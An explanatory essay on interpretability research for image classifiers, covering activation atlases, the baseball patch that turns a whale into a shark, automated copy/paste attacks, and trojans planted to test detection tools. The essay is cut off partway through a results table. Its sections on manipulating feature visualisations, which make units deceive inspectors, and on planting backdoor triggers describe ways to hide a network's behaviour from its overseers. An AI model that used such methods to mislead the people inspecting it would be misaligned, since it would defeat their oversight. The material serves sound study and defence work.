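# Using interpretability to attack, edit and reverse engineer neural networks, and whether it scales

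## Three ways to test whether a network has been understood

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. A training procedure starts with random values and adjusts them over many examples until the network's answers are good. The trained network may tell a beagle from a basset hound without anyone knowing what rule it uses. Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that looks for such rules. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe its aim as understanding the mechanisms inside a network to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals.

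Explanations of networks are easy to produce but hard to check. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) rank three ways of checking them. The weakest is to look at a picture of what excites some part of a network, see that it resembles a dog, and conclude that this part detects dogs. That treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. It is somewhat better to predict that the part will respond more reliably to photographs with dogs than to photographs without them, and then test the prediction. They ask for a more demanding test, which is whether the explanation helps a person do something useful with the network.

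### Casper's list and the tests behind it

A reader commenting on *A survey on over 300 works about interpretability*, the post that announced the survey, asked which results to name in a five-minute talk on the field's greatest achievements. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher and co-author of the survey, listed thirteen works in three groups. Nine used interpretability to make adversaries, which are inputs designed to make a network err. Two used it for manual fine-tuning, in which a person edits a network to change its behaviour in a predictable way. The last two reverse engineered a computation. Casper marked these with an asterisk because he did not expect such methods to scale well beyond toy problems.

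The count is probably lopsided because a single input that fools a network is already a result, while a reverse engineer has to get a whole computation right. A revised version of the survey cites more works for the same purposes, but the order is unchanged, with twelve for adversaries, five for edits and three for reverse engineering. The asterisk covers two different cases. One of the reverse-engineered networks does only modular arithmetic, which is a toy problem. The other work concerns a family of neurons in a full image classifier. That task is real, so the doubt has to be about how small a part of the network the explanation covers.

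Casper later restated the three groups as tests of whether an interpretability tool has engineering value:

- Prediction: the tool helps someone make new predictions about how the system will handle interesting inputs. Designing adversaries belongs here, and so does finding trojans, which are hidden misbehaviours that somebody has planted in a network and that a particular trigger sets off.
- Control: the tool guides changes to the system's parameters, for example to remove a trojan cleanly.
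- Replacement: someone abandons a system that does a nontrivial task and uses a simpler, reverse-engineered alternative in its place.

A perfect reconstruction of a toy network would not pass the replacement test, which requires the network to be nontrivial. The control test is a little narrower than research practice. Researchers also overwrite a network's internal signals while it runs, without changing its parameters, and this tests their understanding in much the same way.

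Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that interpretability methods should be evaluated by whether they yield true statements, rather than by the usual standard of usefulness. They prefer to treat a neural network as a biologist treats an organism, and to judge claims about it by whether experiments could prove them false. In practice, this is close to the usefulness standard. Their example of a falsifiable claim is that someone who understands a piece of a network should be able to predict what changes when its weights change, which is very nearly Casper's control test.

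Passing one of these tests is still only limited evidence that a network has been understood. An attack can be found by trial and error, with little help from the explanation that accompanies it. An edit can work for a reason its designer never considered, and a replacement can match the original network on every input tested but on few others. According to Räuker and colleagues, a test validates an interpretation only for the kind of data used in the test.

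### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The output a is the neuron's activation, which depends on the input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

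Most layers in an image network are convolutional. Each neuron in such a layer applies one small grid of weights, say 3×3 or 5×5, at every position in the image, so a pattern gets the same response in a corner as in the centre. The resulting map of activations is called a channel, and researchers usually refer to the whole channel as one neuron.

The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. An image classifier has a logit for each class, and a language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, has a logit for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Many experiments measure logits directly, because a change that barely affects the probabilities can still have a clear effect on the logits.

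InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, appears often in this research. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, designed it for the 2014 ImageNet contest, in which networks sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It won with a top-5 error of about 6.67%, according to *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019), meaning that its five best guesses missed the right class for roughly one photograph in fifteen.

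InceptionV1 takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers with parameters, most of them inside nine "inception modules". Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions side by side on the same input, together with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and stacks all the outputs. Larger convolutions take more computation, so a 1×1 convolution first reduces the number of channels. In module 3b, for instance, it reduces 256 channels to 32 before the 5×5 convolution. The modules are named 3a and 3b, 4a to 4e, and 5a and 5b, often with "mixed" in front, and a label such as 4e:55 means channel 55 in module 4e. Between 3a and 5b, the output goes from 28×28 positions with 256 channels to 7×7 positions with 1,024 channels.

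The per-layer figures from Szegedy and colleagues add up to about 6.8 million parameters for InceptionV1 and 5,488 output channels across its nine modules. The network was small even for its time. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) gives 60 million parameters for AlexNet and 138 million for VGG-19, two other well-known classifiers of the period. InceptionV1's size is convenient for interpretability because a determined team can examine it neuron by neuron, yet it does something that nobody knows how to program by hand.

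### Tools and obstacles

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve, fur or a car wheel. Sometimes a single neuron corresponds to a feature. More generally, Olah and colleagues treat features as directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons.

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what a neuron or direction responds to. The researcher starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the chosen activation until it is high. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation, so the evidence is causal. Synthetic images are not always the most helpful evidence, though. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary photographs that strongly excited a neuron could help people predict its responses better than synthetic images could.

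Attribution estimates how much an internal activation contributed to an output. A common method multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. This takes little compute, but it approximates a curved relationship with a straight line, and Räuker and colleagues warn that the estimate is only as accurate as that approximation.

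Ablation is the more direct check. The researcher removes a component, often by setting its activation to zero, and measures how the network's behavior changes. If a neuron is the network's dog detector, removing it should make the network worse at recognizing dogs, and preferably not much worse at anything else. But the effect can depend on context and on which other components are also missing.

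An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the network gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. In one common form, the attacker may change every pixel, but each by no more than a tiny fixed amount, so the photograph looks the same as the original. In another, the attacker may change a small area in any way, which leaves a visible patch, like a sticker. The difference matters for the prediction test because a computer can find tiny perturbations by following gradients, without anyone understanding the network. A person can sometimes use an explanation of the network to design a visible patch, then test whether it works.

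A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, where a neuron in module 4c responds to cars. The weights let wheels excite the neuron at the bottom of its input window and car windows excite it at the top, so a reader of the weights can see how the network combines these parts to detect a car.

The next layer no longer has a clean car neuron. Instead, the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, with the features overlapping. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can distinguish them from the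 overall pattern, though with some interference.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. For example, the channel 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such neurons make circuits much harder to read. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately.

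Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It rewrites each activation vector x as a combination of entries from a large dictionary of directions, usually with many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

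where x̂ is the reconstruction, the numbers f say how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many entries at once. The hope is that each entry will then have one meaning. The reconstruction is never perfect, so some of what the network computes is missing from the translation.

### Five meanings of "scale"

Casper's caveat depends on whether reverse engineering will scale, but "scale" has at least five meanings that are easy to confuse. A method can scale well in one sense and badly in another. This may partly explain why Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, could report both a fast-rising number of success stories and a reception that ranged from scepticism to dismissal.

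In the plainest sense, a method scales if it can run on a larger network with a practical amount of compute and its output is still readable. InceptionV1 has about 7 million parameters, while large language models have many billions. Räuker and colleagues therefore urge researchers to state their computing requirements.

The difficulty of the task matters separately from the size of the network, since a large network can do something trivial. Many methods have been tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Räuker and colleagues object that a network for such a simple task has little practical use and could sometimes be replaced with a model that is transparent from the start. They give the capsule network, a design in which groups of neurons each represent one feature, as a cautionary example. It performed impressively on MNIST but had not become competitive beyond CIFAR-10, a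 set of small photographs in ten classes, let alone on ImageNet.

Another test is how much of the network's behaviour has been explained. Olah and colleagues concede that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about the whole model's behaviour, and they hope that enough narrow statements will add up to broader ones. A perfect account of one channel in InceptionV1 leaves 5,487 others unexplained in its inception modules alone. Räuker and colleagues find that cherry-picking examples is widespread. They want methods tried on neurons or tasks drawn at random or picked by an adversary, because success on the most legible circuit is weak evidence of success on a typical one.

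Human labour per finding may be the tightest constraint. Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, after which they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". If each finding takes an expert a week, a network with a thousand times as many features would take too long to study, however sound the method. Räuker and colleagues conclude that people should screen explanations that machines generate. A method that looks impractical today could therefore become practical through automation alone.

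The remaining meaning is performance against a simpler method, which an engineer would ask about first. A hand-designed attack has to be compared with what an automatic search finds in the same time, a careful edit with a short round of ordinary retraining, and a reverse-engineered replacement with a small transparent model fitted to the same data. In *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, Casper complains more broadly that the field has produced much research but few tools that help with real problems. A method can work on a huge network and a hard task, explain most of a behaviour with little human effort, and still perform worse than a simpler method.

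## Activation atlases and the baseball that turns a whale into a shark

In March 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong et al., 2019), which introduced a way to map what a whole layer of InceptionV1 represents and used the map to design pictures that fool the network. Earlier methods could visualise every neuron in a layer one at a time, but the network seldom uses a neuron in isolation. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, from which a reader would learn less about English than from a list of common words. Earlier methods could also visualise the activations from a single photograph, which shows real combinations of neurons, but only the ones that photograph produces.

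### Building the map

An activation atlas starts with a million random photographs from ImageNet's training set. A layer can produce hundreds of activation vectors for one photograph, one for each position. Carter and colleagues keep one vector per photograph, chosen at random but away from the edges. This gives them a million vectors, each with perhaps 512 numbers, although they found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

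An algorithm called UMAP, designed to keep neighbours in the original space close together, then places each vector on a flat page. The researchers draw a grid over the page, average the vectors in each cell, and use feature visualisation to make a small image, or icon, for each average.

Feature visualisation usually searches for an image whose activation vector h has a large dot product with a target vector v. But a dot product rewards length as well as direction, so an image can score well by exciting many neurons strongly in the wrong proportions. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply it by a power of the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

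(h · v) × cosⁿ(h, v) = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Suppose v has length 1. One image produces an h of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5, and another produces an h of length 4 with a cosine of 0.9. Their dot products are 5 and 3.6, so the first image scores higher under the usual objective. With n = 4 the scores become about 0.3 and 2.4, and the second image scores higher. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which reuses the method, uses this fourth power and keeps the angle term from falling below 0.1. Carter and colleagues also "whiten" the activations, rescaling the space so that the vectors spread equally in all directions. This improved the icons, though they admit they do not fully understand why.

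An icon suggests what a cell represents, but not how it affects the answer. For that, the atlas uses attribution, here the activation vector h times the gradient of the logit for class c:

h · ∇ₕ logit(c)

Repeating this for each of ImageNet's classes gives 1,000 numbers, and averaging them over a cell indicates which classes the cell tends to support. The estimate is exact in module 5b, the last before the logits, because the relationship there is linear, but it is only approximate in earlier modules. The labels near the start of the network are fairly arbitrary, because a texture with no context is weak evidence for any class.

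In the atlas for module 4c, animal heads occupy one corner and shade into fur, then legs, then bare ground and water. Sand and water are separate, and both support the class "sandbar"; in the 5b atlas, a single icon combines them. But an atlas can show only combinations of activations that occurred in the sampled photographs, and it hides how neurons combine to produce them. A badly chosen grid can average out an important feature, and positions in one layer's atlas do not correspond to those in the next. Carter and colleagues tried standard clustering algorithms instead of the grid but judged the resulting images less interpretable.

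### From an odd icon to a pasted baseball

An atlas of a whole layer is too crowded to find mistakes in, so Carter and colleagues also made maps that compare two classes. They keep only the activations that contribute strongly to either class, and place each icon horizontally by the difference between its two attributions. Activations that support one class appear on the left, those that support the other on the right, and those that support both about equally in the middle. Another layout algorithm, t-SNE, groups similar activations vertically.

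One of these maps compares "grey whale" with "great white shark". Much of what the network uses to recognise the shark is unsurprising, such as the water and triangular fins that Carter (2019) mentions in a post of the same title on Google's research blog. But one icon could show either white teeth in a pink mouth or the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector appears in layer 5b, in an atlas made only from activations that support "great white shark". There, its attribution is to many kinds of ball, with "baseball" first.

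If the network uses one feature for both teeth and stitching, a baseball should count as evidence for a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small picture of a baseball into an ImageNet photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the top answer became "baseball".

The second change fits the same explanation. Contributions from different positions in 5b add up, so a larger patch adds more to every class it supports. In an invented example, the whale photograph starts with logits of 10 for whale, 9 for shark and 0 for baseball, and each unit of patch adds 2 to shark and 5 to baseball. One unit gives 10, 11 and 5, so the top class is shark, but four units give 10, 17 and 20, which makes it baseball. The patch changes the label to shark only while it is small enough for the sea and the fin to keep shark ahead of baseball.

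The comparison between "snorkel" and "scuba diver" led to a similar attack. The scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, with a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues added an image resembling that icon to a snorkel photograph, and they report much the same pattern of results as with the baseball. They attribute this to the network using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. They call detectors like these, which respond to very different things that look alike, "multi-use" features.

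Comparing frying pans with woks revealed a different kind of error. The wok side of the map had noodle-like icons with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Noodles do not look like a wok, but Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set contained more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. Pasting noodles beside a frying pan lowered the original classification less than the earlier patches had. This fits the noodle icons' position closer to the middle of the map, although the researchers offered that explanation only after reporting the result. *Introducing Activation Atlases*, from OpenAI, calls the noodles the most interesting example because they are correlated with the right answer but do not cause it, as in some problems of bias and fairness.

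### How often the patches worked

One successful example could be luck, so Carter and colleagues tested ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet training images from the class it was meant to disguise. The patches changed the model's classification to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Trying all four corners and several sizes, and keeping the most effective combination, raised this to about 1 in 2. Such a small gain from so many extra attempts suggests that poor placement was not the main reason for the failures.

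Success rates varied widely around the average. According to OpenAI, the noodles fooled the network 45% of the time, while some patches that exploited multi-use features succeeded up to 93% of the time. The noodles were therefore about average over many images, though they did poorly on the one photograph that Carter and colleagues chose as an example.

A patch might also work simply by covering up the whale. To check for this, the researchers compared each attack with a patch of random noise, which covers the same area without looking like a baseball. This is a sensible control for covering the whale, but a weak test of whether the atlas helped. A better test would measure how often a patch made from an arbitrary photograph, such as one of a teapot, changes the model's label from whale to shark.

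Carter and colleagues tested only one network. They note that not every class comparison reveals such a patch, and that some icons work less well than others or not at all. They also say that adversarial patches, which a computer optimises pixel by pixel, are far more effective and reliable, and that anyone searching for patches systematically should probably use another approach. Other researchers later automated the search for natural images to paste. In MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a copy of a WIRED article, Chris Olah, one of the atlas's creators, agrees that saboteurs have easier methods. He was excited that people could learn enough about the inside of a network to break it deliberately.

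The atlas is therefore a poor way to attack a network compared with a simpler method. Its makers also list computing time as a drawback, since building an atlas generally takes between several minutes and several hours. The attack also needs a person to choose two classes, notice an odd icon and think of something to paste. Jeff Clune, then a professor at the University of Wyoming and not involved in the work, told WIRED that the atlas was a useful step but of somewhat limited use for now, because networks were growing much faster than the methods for interpreting them.

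Newer image networks may also be harder for people to interpret. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about features in six vision transformers, a more recent design than InceptionV1's. Participants had to predict where in a new image a feature would respond, or describe what it represented. Features in four general-purpose "foundation" models were less interpretable than those in networks of the same size trained on labelled images. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark Colin and Goetschalckx examined, so greater capability alone does not seem to explain the difference.

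### Can the icons be trusted?

Olah worried that people might read familiar concepts into these pictures, and told WIRED that with interpretability "maybe you're fooling yourself". Later work found that a network's owner can also use the pictures to mislead other people.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this on InceptionV1 itself. They started from the fact that a feature visualisation begins as noise and looks unlike a photograph at every stage of the optimisation. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Three more units, with a large constant k, then produce a deceptive unit A:

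B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A behaves like the feather unit. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A behaves like the doughnut unit. Anyone who visualises A will get a doughnut, even though A ignores doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a small modification, they could make units display any pattern they liked, including the Mona Lisa.

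An inspector who examined the architecture could notice the extra units. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, removed that clue by changing only the existing weights. They train the network so that, across the artificial images the optimiser passes through, a unit's activation rises steadily towards an image the attacker has chosen. A second term in the training objective keeps responses to photographs close to their old values. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made the visualisation of the "wolf spider" unit take on a Dalmatian's eyes and fur, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. Across 16 networks of different depths and widths, those with more parameters tended to match the chosen image more closely and lose less accuracy.

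As a simple defence, Bareeva and colleagues suggest looking at the photographs that activate the unit most. After their attack, the top nine photographs for the wolf spider unit had much the same content as before. This defence does not protect against every attack. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) presents ProxPulse, a method that changes both the synthetic images and the top photographs while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

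Some of that change was probably real, however. In one layer of AlexNet, the ranking of photographs by how strongly they excited a channel became weakly negatively correlated with the original ranking, which Nanfack and colleagues say indicates a likely change in what the channels do. If their function did change, the new pictures are not entirely misleading. They also found that circuits partly resisted ProxPulse, with one circuit keeping at least half of its main channels in each earlier layer. A second method, CircuitBreaker, changed the circuits as well, but it worked less well on several at once.

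All of these attacks require someone to tamper with the network, and nobody had tampered with the one that Carter and colleagues mapped. Another experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant to the atlas because it used an unmodified InceptionV1. They tested whether the network processes a visualisation of an output such as "cat" in the same way as photographs of cats. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored roughly 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third.

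This evidence does not apply directly to the atlas. Geirhos and colleagues tested images that push a single output as high as possible, while an atlas icon is optimised to reproduce an average of activations from real photographs, which should keep it closer to ordinary data. Still, the average may not match any actual photograph, and the optimiser can find an image that produces it through processing unlike that of any photograph. The baseball-like detector does at least appear in 5b, in the part of the network where visualisations and photographs were more alike.

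Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Suppose someone knows only which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest outputs, and what those two values are. If they guess that the output for any other input is halfway between them, they will be wrong by at most half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another network can have the same extremes and behave very differently elsewhere. Similarly, knowing the highest and lowest points in a country doesn't tell you the height of a particular town. This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that visualisations of ordinary trained networks are usually misleading, but better pictures of the same extremes would not remove the problem. *VITAL* (2025) introduces a method that brings visualisations closer to the statistics of real images, and notes that the field still lacks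 exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics for judging them.

### What the baseball still establishes

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network and another method to confirm the resulting hypotheses. The baseball experiment already worked this way, because its hypothesis came from the icon but its test used an ordinary photograph of a baseball and measured the network's answer. InceptionV1 would still have changed its answer from whale to shark even if the icon were completely misleading, so the result holds as a fact about the network's behaviour. The larger test shows that it didn't depend on one lucky image.

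The icon may not have been needed to form the hypothesis. The attribution label for the odd shark detector was "baseball", the label for the shiny object in the scuba map was "steam locomotive", and the label for the noodles was "carbonara". A list of features that support one class but are better evidence for another would have suggested much the same patches. The labels come from activations on real photographs, so the doubts about synthetic images do not apply to them. But they also weaken the case that the pictures themselves led to the hypotheses.

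The baseball's effect is more certain than the explanation that the network uses one detector for both teeth and stitching. The baseball might push the network towards "shark" through some other feature, such as a curved edge or a patch of white against dark water. One could test this by removing the suspected direction from the activations in 5b and pasting the baseball in again. If the shark logit still rose as much as before, the teeth-and-stitching explanation would be wrong, even though it had led to a successful attack.

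## Searching for fooling features automatically

Designing a patch from an activation atlas took a lot of human work. Between 2021 and 2024, Stephen Casper and various co-authors tried to automate this work, then measured how much the automated output helped people.

### Patches from an image generator

Attack algorithms usually adjust pixels directly, and the result tends to look like noise. It shows that the network can fail, but little about which real objects might make it fail. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues wanted attacks more like the eyespots on a butterfly's wings, which fool many predators in many conditions and are easy to describe.

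They therefore adjusted the inside of an image generator, BigGAN, instead of the pixels. A generator is a network that turns random numbers and a class label into a picture. Changing the activations in its middle layers tends to change shapes, colours and textures. The method searches for a change δ to those activations that minimises the average of

L[C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y] + R[A(x, δ, t, l)]

over many photographs x, distortions t and positions l. Here A makes the patch and pastes it into the photograph, C is the classifier under attack, and y is the class the attacker wants. L is minus the logarithm of the probability that C gives to y, so it is about 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.7 at 50%. The attacker does not control x, t or l, so the patch has to work on different photographs, when blurred or rotated, and wherever it lands. R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

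A patch could succeed just by depicting the target class. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues can add three terms to R, which favour patches that look realistic, that a classifier confidently assigns to a single class, and that do not look like y. These terms do not always remove every resemblance to the target. One patch meant to suggest a pufferfish looked like a crane but still had a pufferfish's colours and patterning, which may stand out more when the patch is small.

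### From coloured circles to a traffic light

In one attack, Casper and colleagues tried to make a ResNet50 classifier mistake bees for flies. A patch optimised pixel by pixel contained no recognisable object, but the generator's patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. A traffic light also has coloured circles, so they pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network's prediction changed from a bee, with 55% confidence, to a fly, with 97% confidence.

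A synthetic patch can work through a pattern that people do not notice. If this patch had worked that way, a traffic light chosen for its visible resemblance to the patch would probably have had little effect. The same procedure suggested pasting a blue object beside an Indian elephant, which made the network classify the image as "African elephant".

However, these examples are selected. The researchers allowed themselves ten natural pictures for each of these attacks and illustrate each attack with the six photographs, out of 50, in which the target's confidence rose most. They describe this part of the evaluation as a proof of concept.

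The researchers also tried ordinary feature visualisation on the same pairs of classes. Images optimised for the "fly" output contained little resembling a traffic light, and images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". A visualisation of "fly" shows what is typical of flies, whereas the patch search is for features that make the network classify a bee as a fly. When the researchers searched for patches that make it classify a traffic light as a fly, they got different features. The comparison is not quite a test of activation atlases, because their class maps also use attribution.

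Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method for making synthetic patches. For each version, they collected 250 patches that the network did not assign to the target class when shown alone, and tested each patch on 100 photographs. Confidence in the target varied widely, largely because they chose the targets at random, but the pixel-by-pixel version was the least effective. Real pictures of the target class, shrunk to the same size, produced an average confidence of only 0.24%.

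The patches also worked when printed. The researchers generated another 100, printed the best ten, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The network's average confidence in the intended class was 31%, more than half its average for the same patches on screen. The standard deviation was 32 percentage points, so some printed patches worked very well and others hardly at all.

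Training a network on the attacks can make it more resistant to them. For five pairs of similar classes, including grey whale and great white shark, this training raised accuracy at telling the two apart by an average of 42 percentage points. The test used the same kinds of attack as the training, and the network had only two classes to choose from.

### Letting a computer choose the picture

A person still had to look at the coloured circles and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with a method called SNAFUE, which searches a library of 265,457 natural pictures. For each pair of classes, it works as follows:

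1. It makes 30 synthetic patches with the generator and keeps the ten most effective.
2. It runs these patches and the library pictures through the classifier and records the activations in the second-to-last layer.
3. It selects the 300 library pictures whose activations are most similar in direction to those of any patch. It leaves out pictures for which the target class is among the classifier's top ten answers.
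4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions in 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most increase confidence in the target.

The library's activations only have to be computed once, so making synthetic patches takes most of the time. The researchers knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, including three from the activation atlas. SNAFUE found pictures that worked for all nine, and in most cases the features it selected were similar to those people had found.

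The researchers then ran a much larger search on a ResNet18, a smaller classifier. They paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 selected pictures. They defined a picture's success rate as the share of photographs that the network assigns to the target class with the picture added, minus the share without it. Of the selected pictures, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%. For about one in five pairs, the best picture reached that rate.

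As a control, Casper and colleagues repeated the test with pieces cut from photographs of the target class itself, and only 10.4% of those succeeded at least half the time. SNAFUE's 6.9% success rate is about two thirds of that. A control with random library pictures, screened in the same way, would show more directly how much comparing activations contributes.

SNAFUE did much worse when the classes had little in common. The researchers tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, because clothing often appears with people and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is dangerous. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures did. Either SNAFUE missed better pictures, or natural objects seldom have whatever makes the synthetic patches effective.

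Some of the errors it found probably come from the training data. Cats make the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Others seem to come from the way the network represents images, as with the baseball. The network treats black and white birds as evidence for killer whales, and red or orange cars as evidence for fiddler crabs.

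A person must still look at the ten pictures and decide what they have in common, which is not always possible. The pictures that made the network mistake damselflies for dragonflies had no obvious common feature. Those that made it mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of dog, shared too many features, including brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Some errors were not very surprising, such as mistaking a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant because the pasted pictures showed African elephants.

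Casper and colleagues also tried to automate this judgement. One model captioned each picture, and ChatGPT summarised the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. The summary for the black and white birds mentioned birds but not their colouring, and the one for the red and orange cars mentioned vehicles. ChatGPT found no common theme in the captions for the pictures of parallel lines. The researchers concluded that a person was clearly better at the task.

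Automating the search meant that nobody had to invent the attacks, but someone had to interpret the pictures it produced, one set for each of 5,000 pairs of classes.

### How much these methods look inside

In the bee attack, the researchers changed the generator's activations. They used the classifier only to calculate how its answer would change as the patch changed, and did not need to examine any neurons. The traffic light is good evidence that they could predict an error, but not that they knew the mechanism behind it. SNAFUE goes a little further by using the classifier's own activations to compare pictures, but it does not interpret them.

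Two other works on Casper's list of achievements rely more heavily on the network's internals: *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* by Mu and Andreas (2020) and *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* by Hernandez and colleagues (2022). According to Casper and colleagues, both describe what individual neurons respond to and use the sizes of weights to find neurons that support the wrong class. A picture of whatever excites such a neuron is a good candidate for pasting. Because the search starts from the neurons, an attacker cannot choose two classes and search for what would turn one into the other. Casper and colleagues also note that Hernandez and colleagues designed each of their attacks for a single photograph.

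In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) gave people who were trying to fool a text classifier a tool that marked influential words. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of interpretability tools helping to produce inputs for adversarial training, but the attackers did not need to know what any neuron represented. Researchers have also used the internals of language models to find inputs that defeat their safeguards.

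The remaining works seem to depend little on network internals. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers rely on texture, Leclerc and colleagues (2021) built the debugging framework 3DB, and Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used image generators to look for errors. Casper and colleagues describe all three as searches over changes to the input, such as a different texture. They group *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain and colleagues, 2022) with methods that analyse a network's mistakes on a test set, although its title suggests more of a focus on internals. All four may be useful for debugging, but their successes provide little evidence about whether understanding a network's internals helps in attacking it.

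### Planting faults for people to find

It is hard to measure how well a tool finds unknown faults, because nobody knows how many there are. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 and tested whether interpretability tools could help people find them. To plant the trojans, they altered a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

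The trojans were of three kinds, with four of each:

- A patch trojan responds to a small pasted image. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network answer "bullfrog". These worked between 92% and 98% of the time.
- A style trojan responds when the whole photograph takes on a certain look. A photograph in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream". These worked between 82% and 100% of the time.
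- A natural-feature trojan responds to an object that is already in the photograph. A fork makes the network answer "cicada". These worked between 31% and 43% of the time.

Half the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, and the other half worked only on photographs of one class. For example, a strawberry made the network classify a red wolf as a goose but was not supposed to affect how it classified other animals.

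The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. To make the task easy, they gave the tools images that already contained a patch trigger, then checked how well the highlighted area matched the patch. Most tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the answer changes, beat it consistently.

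The main test was harder, because the tools had to produce pictures of the triggers without seeing any examples. TABOR, a method for detecting trojans, tries to reconstruct the trigger directly. Four other tools used feature visualisation. They built the image either from waves (Fourier) or with a small image-generating network (CPPN), and visualised either the output neuron for the target class or ten inner neurons that supported it. The remaining tools were adversarial patches built pixel by pixel, SNAFUE, and two versions of the generator method, one that adjusts the generator's activations and one that retrains the generator.

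For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Averaging the scores that Casper and colleagues published gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
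|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
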